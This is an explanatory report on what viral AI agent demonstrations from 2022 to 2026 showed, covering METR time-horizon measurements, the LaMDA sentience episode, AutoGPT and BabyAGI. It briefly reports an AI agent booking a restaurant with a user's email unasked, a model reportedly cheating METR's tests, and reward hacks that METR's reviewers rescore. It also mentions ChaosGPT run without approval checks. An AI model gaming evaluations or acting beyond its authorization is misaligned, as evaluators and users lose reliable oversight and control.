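# What viral demonstrations of AI agents have shown about real capability trends, 2022 to 2026

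## What a viral agent demonstration is, and how capability is measured

A viral demonstration is a public display of an AI system that spreads widely before anyone independent has tested it. Since 2022, several have circulated as apparent proof that AI could suddenly do much more on its own. In June 2022, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two small programs that set an AI system working towards a goal without supervision, appeared in spring 2023, as did ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT instructed to destroy humanity. In March 2024, a start-up named Cognition presented Devin as an "AI software engineer". The demonstrations in early 2026 included a web browser built by AI agents and Moltbook, a social network for agents.

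People who watched these demonstrations mostly asked whether they were real. This combined two separate questions, whether the system could do the task at the time and whether systems would be able to do it before long. A demonstration can misrepresent what a system can do now and still indicate what systems will soon be able to do. Recognizing such cases requires some vocabulary and a measure of capability that does not depend on which videos happened to spread.

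### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and plan in words. It takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing actions and using their results to continue towards a goal. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the loop, memory, tools and standing instructions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the source of the measure described below, also describes an agent as consisting of a model and a scaffold.

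Suppose a user asks an agent to make a failing automatic test pass in a small program that converts dates. The scaffold puts this goal in the model's input, along with a list of tools, one for running commands and another for editing files. The model writes a short plan (run the tests, find the fault, repair it) and then requests the first command in an agreed format. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the tests and adds the output to the model's input. The output shows that the program has turned 3 April into 4 March. Working from this longer input, the model requests the file that does the conversion. The scaffold supplies it, the model requests an edit that swaps day and month, and the scaffold makes the edit. The tests now pass, the model writes that the task is finished, and the loop stops.

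A mistake at one step stays in the text the model uses to produce the next step, so more can go wrong in longer tasks. Someone who sees only the repaired program cannot tell whether the repair was due mainly to the model, the scaffold, a very precise instruction, or a person who stepped in halfway.

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, got some evidence of how much the scaffold contributes when it moved its tests from one software framework to another and ran five models in both, on the same tasks. On the measure explained below, OpenAI's o3 managed tasks of up to 94 minutes in the old framework and 78 in the new one, and the older GPT-4o fell from about nine minutes to six. Other models' results barely changed or went up. These changes are small compared with the difference between one generation of models and the next. But both frameworks were competent, and a bad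 scaffold could presumably lower a model's results much more.

The series opens with LaMDA, which was not an agent and only replied to messages, because later episodes followed the same pattern. A person with access to the system published striking output and made a large claim about it, and the public took sides before outsiders could test anything. The claim was about what LaMDA was, whereas later claims were mostly about what a system had done, so counting completed tasks could not have settled it.

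### One chosen run against many scored runs

A benchmark, unlike a demonstration, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and every run counts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its measurements, describes how it tests a new model. Testers first try the model on a small practice set to choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then start six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for "reward hacks", runs in which the agent got the score without doing the task, and the reviewers rescore where necessary. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

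A demonstration usually consists of one run, chosen by its maker. If the run is genuine, it shows that the system did the task once. It doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much help the system had, or whether it would have failed at a slightly different task. Viewers then select again by sharing the most startling of the many clips that people post.

Demonstrations can provide evidence of capability that benchmarks miss. A benchmark contains only tasks that someone thought of in advance and can usually score automatically. It also cannot measure ability beyond its hardest tasks, whereas a demonstration can show a project ten times longer than any in the test set. This mattered in practice by 2026, because agents were solving nearly all the tasks in the best-known test.

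### The time horizon

Most benchmarks are also poor for comparing models across several years. Models from 2022 score close to zero on tests hard enough to separate today's models, and today's models all score close to full marks on tests that suited those from 2022. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* describes this problem in comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with o1, from 2024. It addresses the problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it.

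METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. There are typically about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-examination of the method. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and for each agent METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

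log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of task length lowers it by β, so a larger β means performance falls faster as tasks get longer, while α sets the overall level. METR estimates α and β from the agent's successes and failures.

The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the curve predicts a given success rate. At 50%, the odds are even, so the left side of the equation is zero and t = 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one, so t = 2^((α − log 4)/β), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

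The 80% horizon can be surprisingly short compared with the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Fitting the curve to those two numbers gives a β of about 0.56 and an α of about 4. The predicted chance of success is then about 89% on a ten-minute task and about 26% on an eight-hour task, so success falls gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon will sometimes finish an eight-hour task, and someone who films several attempts may well get an impressive video.

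The odds of success also differ from task to task. Among METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. A demonstrator who knows which tasks the model reliably completes can therefore show it succeeding every time.

### The measured series

The table gives METR's 50% horizons for selected leading models. The first four rows come from the revised test that METR released in early 2026, which has 228 tasks instead of the original 170. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source.

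| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
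| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. For models since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. Forecasters have relied heavily on these rates.

The individual time horizons are less reliable than their growth rate. GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes in the table but 2 hours 17 minutes in the example above because METR changed the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined a related weakness, which is that METR treats each human time as exact when it may rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people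 would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for an AI system rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line, and found that it barely rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, part of the climb from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 was easier than it appears on the chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth. The statistical model is fitted without release dates, so it does not create the trend.

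METR's revised test has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more; METR timed humans on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few harder ones remained to set an upper limit on its estimate, and the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that the organisation was serious in calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. In June METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at all, which Metavert attributes to the model's cheating.

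METR responded with a new set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for a horizon of about one human working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but plausible, since a horizon of twelve hours in February 2026 that doubled every 4.3 months would reach forty hours in late September.

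### What the measure does not mean

A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended, as readers often assume. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. By a long task, METR means something more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of what one has already tried.

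This distinction gets harder to maintain as tasks grow. Almost nobody can split an hour of debugging among several people, but most projects that take months can be divided. Cotra suspects that many of them are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a single number for task length would stop being informative.

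The professionals METR compares agents with see each task for the first time, as a freelancer would, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and produce results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels of capability.

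Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the gap between tidy tasks and actual work is large. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The research group Epoch AI gave tasks from its own daily work to six models, including the two at the top of its general capability index. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's series with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements, which concern a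 stated set of tasks, but it is also a good reason not to read the chart as a description of office work.

Measured horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra points out that by early 2026 agents had produced imperfect versions of a few extremely well-specified projects, including a browser and a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. A precise specification and a ready-made set of tests seem to help agents a great deal.

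The time horizon is thus a rough measure, useful for estimating the order of magnitude of capability and the direction of change. That is often enough to judge demonstrations, because when claims about them are wrong, they tend to be wrong by a lot.

### Three questions for every case

The same questions apply to each episode from LaMDA to Moltbook:

1. Was the literal claim true when its promoters made it?
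2. Did the ability that the demonstration appeared to show later become real?
3. How long did that take?

The literal claim is what a demonstration's makers or promoters said the system was or had done. It can differ considerably from what the audience believed it saw, and a careful maker can say something true while a misleading impression spreads widely. The best evidence on the literal claim is an independent check, in which people who did not make the demonstration test it using the system, its code or its data.

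Whether the ability later became real depends on how it is described. By any reasonable standard, agents could write software in 2025, but that does not mean they could replace a software engineer. The description has to come from the demonstration itself, because any prediction can be made to look correct by weakening it afterwards. The third question is how long it took after the demonstration for the ability to enter routine use or be confirmed by an independent test, not just shown in another striking video.

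A hypothetical clip from March 2023 that appeared to show an agent doing a full day's programming alone would have badly misrepresented the agents of that month. Eight hours is about 137 times the 3.5 minutes that METR measured for GPT-4. On METR's central estimates, the best models passed eight hours between November 2025 and February 2026, a little under three years after the clip. Those estimates are for a 50% chance of success on tidy tasks, so a viewer who expected a dependable colleague would have had to wait longer.

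## LaMDA, June 2022: an engineer says a chatbot is sentient

On 11 June 2022 the *Washington Post* published *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). The engineer, Blake Lemoine, worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and believed that LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), one of the company's chatbots, was sentient, or able to feel. He had been testing LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful speech since the previous autumn. According to the article, he was talking to it about religion when it began producing text about its rights and personhood, and he decided to press further.

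In April Lemoine sent Google executives a document built around an interview with LaMDA. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine then spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee and brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA. He later said he had only made the introduction, because LaMDA had asked him to find an attorney (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and he went public. The company had fired him by the end of July (Fortune, 2022).

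Lemoine's claim varied with his audience. In his document for executives, he wrote that nobody could yet definitively answer whether LaMDA was sentient. His last message to some 200 colleagues had the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", and this stronger claim is the one that spread. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it.

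### One interview from nine conversations

According to the methodology note in Lemoine's internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the interview combines nine conversations, though it reads as one. Lemoine held four of them with LaMDA on 28 March 2022, and a collaborator held the other five two days later. They cut the text to a length someone might enjoy reading in one sitting, reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions. They kept LaMDA's replies verbatim, but sometimes joined several into one where they had prompted it to "continue" or "go on". The version Lemoine published in June opens with a shorter note, which mentions the merged sessions and the reworded questions but not the reordering or the joined replies.

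Lemoine was open about the editing and gave his colleagues links to the full transcripts. But the edited version, like a single chosen run of an agent, does not show how often LaMDA gave dull or contrary answers.

The leading questions weakened the transcript as evidence more than the cuts did. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he was "generally assuming" that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. It replied, "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." The collaborator then asked about the nature of its consciousness, and Lemoine asked what they could discuss to show off its sentience to others. Later he told it that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person.

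Lemoine did ask some harder questions, including how he could tell that LaMDA's emotions were real. LaMDA replied that its code contained variables that kept track of them. Lemoine answered that it was a neural network with billions of weights, and that nobody knew how to find feelings in it even if they were there. Of LaMDA's claims, this was the one he was best placed to check, and it was unsupported. LaMDA also produced sentences about spending time with friends and family and about meditating every day. Lemoine remarked that it often described things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom.

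Tiku came closest to an independent check. Lemoine invited her to talk to LaMDA, and she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no, it thought of itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said it had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. When she followed his advice on phrasing, the conversation flowed. His explanation may well be right, but it weakens his own interview as evidence of sentience, because he had treated LaMDA as a person throughout.

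Four months earlier, an outsider had proposed a better test in *Hey, Google engineer! I need your help* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Someone at Google would put twelve questions to LaMDA three times each, with no tuning, and send back all 36 replies, which would show how much the answers varied from run to run. In June, Google was still unwilling to give academics access, according to the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had asked for it.

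### How LaMDA produced its answers

Google had described the system in a January 2022 paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People wrote the training text, and they usually answer "How are you feeling?" with a first-person report of a feeling, so the model learned to do the same.

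The second stage, fine-tuning, relied on human ratings. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible reply fitted the context and did not contradict anything earlier. An interesting reply was unexpected, witty or insightful, or was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity. Five people rated each reply, and a quality counted as present if at least three agreed that it was. Another group of raters checked replies from 8,000 further conversations against a list of safety objectives.

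LaMDA then learned to predict these ratings for its own replies. In use, it generated several candidate replies, discarded those with a low predicted safety rating, and sent the user the one that scored highest on this sum:

score = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a reply would earn that rating. No term in the sum measures whether the reply is true. Suppose a user asks LaMDA whether it is a person, and two candidate replies pass the safety filter. One describes a program that predicts text and has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for a score of 3.6. The other ardently declares that LaMDA is a person and has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, for a score of 4.3. These numbers are invented, but they show how the scoring favors the more striking reply when both make sense in context.

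Google trained LaMDA to get facts right by teaching it to consult a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answered. But the raters who supplied the training data left out claims the model made as an improvised persona. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example "I baked three cakes last week", which needed no outside source. "I meditate every day" is the same kind of claim. The accuracy training therefore did not cover what LaMDA said about itself. The chat interface did not show which version of the model Lemoine was using, so some details may have differed, but all the versions were built in a similar way.

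The same researchers also tested how readily LaMDA took on a role. They began a conversation with one line in which LaMDA, as Mount Everest, greeted the user, and crowdworkers then questioned it. Raters found 91% of its messages consistent with the role. In one, it gave Edmund Hillary's age when he "first reached the top of me". It sometimes referred to the mountain in the third person, which the researchers attributed to training data that mostly represents people acting as people. If so, LaMDA spoke like a person by default, and Lemoine's questions encouraged it to do so.

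### The squirrel

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, made the comparison that Lemoine's interview lacked. For *Interview with a squirrel*, she used GPT-3, OpenAI's publicly available language model. She wrote an introduction saying that the interviewee was an advanced AI that was secretly a squirrel, followed by a reporter's questions. The model wrote in reply that being a squirrel was very exciting and that it got to run, jump and play all day. Asked about people who doubted this, it invited them to come and see for themselves. With other introductions, it answered as a tyrannosaur, a sentient Magic 8 Ball and the Chicago River.

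Shane acknowledged that she was asking the model leading questions, but said that the interviews with supposedly conscious AIs used them too. GPT-3's training text would also have included many examples of how people expect a conscious AI to talk.

The likelihood ratio makes her argument more exact. It measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. LaMDA would very probably have answered yes to Lemoine's opening question if it were sentient, but its training made that answer about as probable if it were not. The ratio is therefore close to one, and someone who saw a 1% chance of sentience before reading the answer should still see a 1% chance afterward. The denial Tiku got is equally uninformative, because her neutral question made a denial the expected reply.

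Shane's interviews show that the answers follow the prompt whether or not they are true, so such answers cannot settle whether LaMDA had feelings. A system that plays a role on request could still have feelings, as a human actor does. A self-report would be stronger evidence if it stayed the same under neutral and hostile questioning, and stronger still if it matched something researchers could measure inside the system. LaMDA's self-reports met neither condition, and the posts about consciousness that agents published on Moltbook in 2026 raise the same problem.

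### What the experts rejected

Two days after the *Post*'s article, Kahn (2022) collected AI researchers' reactions in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* and found that they rejected Lemoine's claim almost unanimously. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. The linguist Emily Bender told Tiku that people had built machines that "mindlessly generate words" but had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. The critics mostly argued from how language models work, not from any test of LaMDA. Their argument was a sound reason to discount the transcript, but a weaker reason to be certain that no such system could feel anything, because there was no agreed theory of what sentience requires.

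Some critics objected to having the discussion at all. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, told Vice that it felt like "a well-calibrated distraction". She said that researchers had to spend their time refuting nonsense while the companies that benefited from the story took control of decision-making and core infrastructure. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team until the company forced them out, argued in *We Warned Google people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening* (2022) that if people call a product sentient, its wrongdoing looks like the work of an independent being and not of the company that built it. That risk is real, but it has no bearing on whether LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine was also concerned about other harms, and by late July he was telling interviewers that he cared less about convincing the public of LaMDA's sentience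 than about its bias against some races and religions.

A minority thought the question legitimate without endorsing Lemoine's answer. Agüera y Arcas, who had helped dismiss the claim inside Google and had co-written the LaMDA paper, argued in *The Economist* that same week that neural networks were striding towards consciousness. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had tweeted in February that the large models of the day might be "slightly conscious". In *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, the philosophers Benjamin Curtis and Julian Savulescu wrote that the claim, if true, would be a milestone in human history, and treated it as a philosophical problem.

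In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, a November 2022 talk that he published in revised form in 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers estimated the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%. They lacked several things that leading theories treat as important, such as senses, a body and unified goals. He thought it reasonable to give at least even odds that developers would build systems with such features within the following decade, and at least even odds that those systems would be conscious. Together, these odds imply a chance of at least 25%. The figures are careful guesses, not measurements, but they show that someone can dismiss Lemoine's evidence without putting the probability at zero.

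Mitchell predicted in June 2022 that people would continue to disagree about whether AI was conscious, with no agreement any time soon. By late 2026 the disagreement had reached company policy. On 8 October Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases where users repeatedly act cruelly for no discernible purpose, and not to ordinary frustration, dark fiction or model testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). Anthropic does not say that Claude is conscious. In the published constitution it uses to train Claude, it calls the question deeply uncertain but live enough to warrant caution. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, had already attacked this position in September.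 In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) states flatly that AIs do not feel or suffer, but his main argument is that a model that learns in training that it may be conscious, and may deserve protection, could come to act as though it were entitled to freedoms, and people might be unable to contain it. That argument would matter even if he were wrong about consciousness. The training he objects to also makes the problem with Lemoine's interview worse, because if a developer trains a model on a position about its own status, whether uncertainty or flat denial, the model's later statements on the subject mostly reflect that choice.

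### Whether anyone judged the capability

The transcript was evidence that LaMDA could hold a long, fluent conversation on almost any subject. In Google's tests before the controversy, raters judged 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible and scored it as more interesting than the crowdworkers used as the human comparison. Thoppilan and colleagues caution that this was a weak baseline, since the workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. The model was much less reliable on facts. In the Everest test, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the raters could not trace to a known source.

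Lemoine also overstated what LaMDA could do. He told Tiku that it had good ideas for proving that P equals NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, and for unifying quantum theory with general relativity. When she asked it for bold ideas about climate change, it suggested taking public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and using reusable bags.

Several experts who rejected the claim that LaMDA was sentient also dismissed its capabilities. Marcus, in *Nonsense on Stilts*, wrote that neither LaMDA nor GPT-3 was "remotely intelligent". He compared them to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that had won a Turing test competition in 2014 but contributed nothing lasting to the field, and doubted that LaMDA and its relatives would play any important role in the future of AI. David Pfau of DeepMind, Google's sister company, predicted that the belief that language models are intelligent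 would one day seem as incredible as the belief that cameras steal souls does now. Others, like Brynjolfsson with his gramophone comparison, did not address what the system could do.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did not think LaMDA was at all sentient, but in *Alright, so here are my comments…* he found the transcript so "mind-bogglingly impressive" that he had to stop and think. In the comments below his post, another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, disagreed about how impressive it was. Barak had put the same questions to GPT-3 and got similar answers, which implied that the fluency was not unique to LaMDA. He noted that each reply needed little more context than that a person was talking to an AI that believed itself sentient, so the transcript gave no evidence of long-term memory or reasoning. Barak's reading of the capability was the most useful because it came from a test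 and identified a specific limit.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than six months after the *Post*'s article, and anyone with a web browser could then have the kind of conversation that had persuaded Lemoine. Like LaMDA, ChatGPT was a language model fine-tuned on human ratings. Marcus's judgement that the transcript was no evidence of sentience still held, but his doubt about the future of such systems was badly wrong, since models of this type went on to power every agent in the later episodes.

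## AutoGPT and BabyAGI, spring 2023: a goal, a loop and 100,000 stars

ChatGPT needed a person to write each message. In spring 2023, two small programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, replaced that person with a loop. The user typed one goal, and the language model then wrote each of its next instructions itself. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 essay by the engineer and writer Shawn Wang, known as swyx, dates AutoGPT's release to 30 March and BabyAGI's to 2 April. Both programs sent text to existing models through OpenAI's paid interface, usually to GPT-4, which had come out about two weeks before AutoGPT.

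Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, first showed AutoGPT as an AI that would develop and run businesses with the sole goal of increasing its user's net worth. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, created BabyAGI after seeing people use ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondering whether GPT-4 could run the whole company (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). A friend came up with the name, which refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the all-round ability of a person. Nakajima added a note to the code saying he was not claiming to have built AGI.

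### BabyAGI's task list

The simplified version of BabyAGI that Nakajima published had 140 lines, of which 105 were working code. Nakajima, in *babyagi*, the description that accompanies the code, sets out a loop with these steps:

1. Take the first task from a list.
2. Send the task and the overall objective to the model, along with relevant earlier results, and treat its reply as the result.
3. Store that result.
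4. Send the model the objective, the latest result and the current list, and ask for new tasks.
5. Ask the model to put the list in order of priority, then start again.

Nakajima called the parts that execute, create and rank tasks "agents", but each was a different prompt to the same model. The program stored its results in a vector database, which keeps each text with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This let the program find the earlier results whose numbers were closest to those of the current task.

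Suppose the objective is to plan a unicorn-themed birthday party for the user's daughter. The model produces a sensible list of tasks: choose a date, find a venue, order a cake. The program sends back "find a venue", and the model recommends a hall. It has no search tool, so the hall may not exist, but the program stores the recommendation as a result. The model then proposes a new task, "contact the hall", which it can't do either. No step in the loop checks whether the planning has progressed.

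Kahn reported that Nakajima's first version did not act on its answers. *BabyAGI*, a guide from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, shows the same limit. Without tools, the program writes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results when it tries to execute them. Other developers soon added tools.

### AutoGPT's cycle

AutoGPT was much bigger, at about 7,300 lines, and could search the web, read and write files, run code and start further agents. At each turn the program sent GPT-4 the goal, a list of permitted commands and the recent history. The model had to reply in a fixed format, with separate fields for its thought, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of its own approach and one command. The program ran the command, added the output to the history and began the next turn. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Chen's code analysis for the venture capital firm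 Sequoia, also describes an optional second call, in which the model judged whether the proposed action was good or bad and why.

By default, Auto-GPT stopped after every turn. The user could then approve one command, approve a series of them, type feedback or quit, according to the project's own description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*. "Continuous mode" removed this check. The description advised against using it because the AI might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". An anonymous user ran ChaosGPT in this mode in April 2023.

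AutoGPT also needed a memory, because GPT-4 could then take in only about 8,000 tokens and a long run produced more than that. The program stored earlier steps and retrieved those that seemed most relevant, much as BabyAGI did. Users could connect several commercial databases to store them. Chen thought a plain file worked just as well, and swyx wondered why people were using a specialised database to store "like 10 things". With most of these databases, the program wiped the memory each time it started, so an agent learned nothing from previous runs.

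Chen asked AutoGPT to plan the daughter's birthday party. In its opening message, the model proposed to review any notes about her preferences, then settle the venue, guests, catering and budget, and finally prepare for problems. The plan was worthy of a professional organiser, but the first command was to read a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist.

An error message like this goes into the history, so the model could recover by asking the user what the girl likes. Chen found that agents often got stuck at such points instead. One tried to open a Twitter post, received an "unauthorized" error, and did not work out that logging in might help. Chen compared the agents to new business-school graduates, very good at describing plausible solutions and very poor at carrying them out.

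### What 100,000 stars counted

AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 21 April 2023, 22 days after its release. Account holders star a project to bookmark it and signal approval, but they need not have downloaded the program or completed a task with it. Chen noted that AutoGPT had more stars than PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and Python, the language AutoGPT is written in. Star counts don't measure use, since Python clearly had more users than AutoGPT.

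Stars also accumulate, since few people remove them. Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* records that Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024. He replaced it with a different experimental framework. SourcePulse's *babyagi*, a later listing, still shows 22,148 stars, many of which presumably date from the old program.

The star count did measure attention, and that attention led developers to write extensions. The number of approved AutoGPT plugins rose from two to almost 20 in two weeks. People posted videos of agents that looked for sales leads, researched products or wrote and tested software. Chen called the demonstrations impressive "albeit cherry-picked".

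### Why the loops failed

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, that all n steps must succeed, and that no step affects another. The chance of finishing the task is then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a 20-step task only 36% of the time and a 50-step task only 8% of the time.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
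|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 steps |

The last column shows why a modest improvement in a model can look like a sudden leap. Reducing errors from 5% of steps to 1% makes the agent only slightly better at any single step, but lets it manage tasks five times as long.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. The formula treats every error as fatal, but an agent that sees the result of its action may correct the error, so the ability to recover can matter as much as accuracy. If an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs four in five of those errors before they do harm, only 1% of steps are fatal, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%.

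AutoGPT sometimes did recover. Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, asked it to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published in The New Atlantis, he describes watching it get unsuitable search results, rewrite the code it was using, switch to another search engine and try again. It then used his email address to book a table without being asked. He mentions no confirmation from the restaurant, so the booking may have been a success, an overreach or an invented result. He deleted the program soon afterwards.

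Errors can also make further errors more likely, because they stay in the model's input. If the model has misunderstood the obstacle, another attempt will probably fail for the same reason. An average of 95% may include a step that the agent can never do, which it then repeats until the user stops it or the money runs out.

Limited memory made this worse. Once the beginning of a run no longer fitted in the model's input, the agent depended on whatever the search retrieved, and it could miss that it had already tried something. LangChain's *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations* reported that ordinary agents sometimes forgot their objective after a few steps. BabyAGI planned a sequence of tasks, while AutoGPT chose one action at a time, and LangChain's developers hoped BabyAGI's explicit list would help. But Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math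 and jargon*, recalls a reviewer's complaint that BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of moving on to the second.

### The tests of 2023

Independent results came months after the GitHub stars, in November 2023, when Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues published *GAIA*, a benchmark of 466 questions for general assistants. One of its authors worked on AutoGPT. The questions require skills such as browsing the web, reading a file or combining facts from several places, and each has one short answer that a program can check. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps, level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and level 3 questions can take any number of steps.

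| Share of questions answered correctly | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that the researchers picked by hand | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

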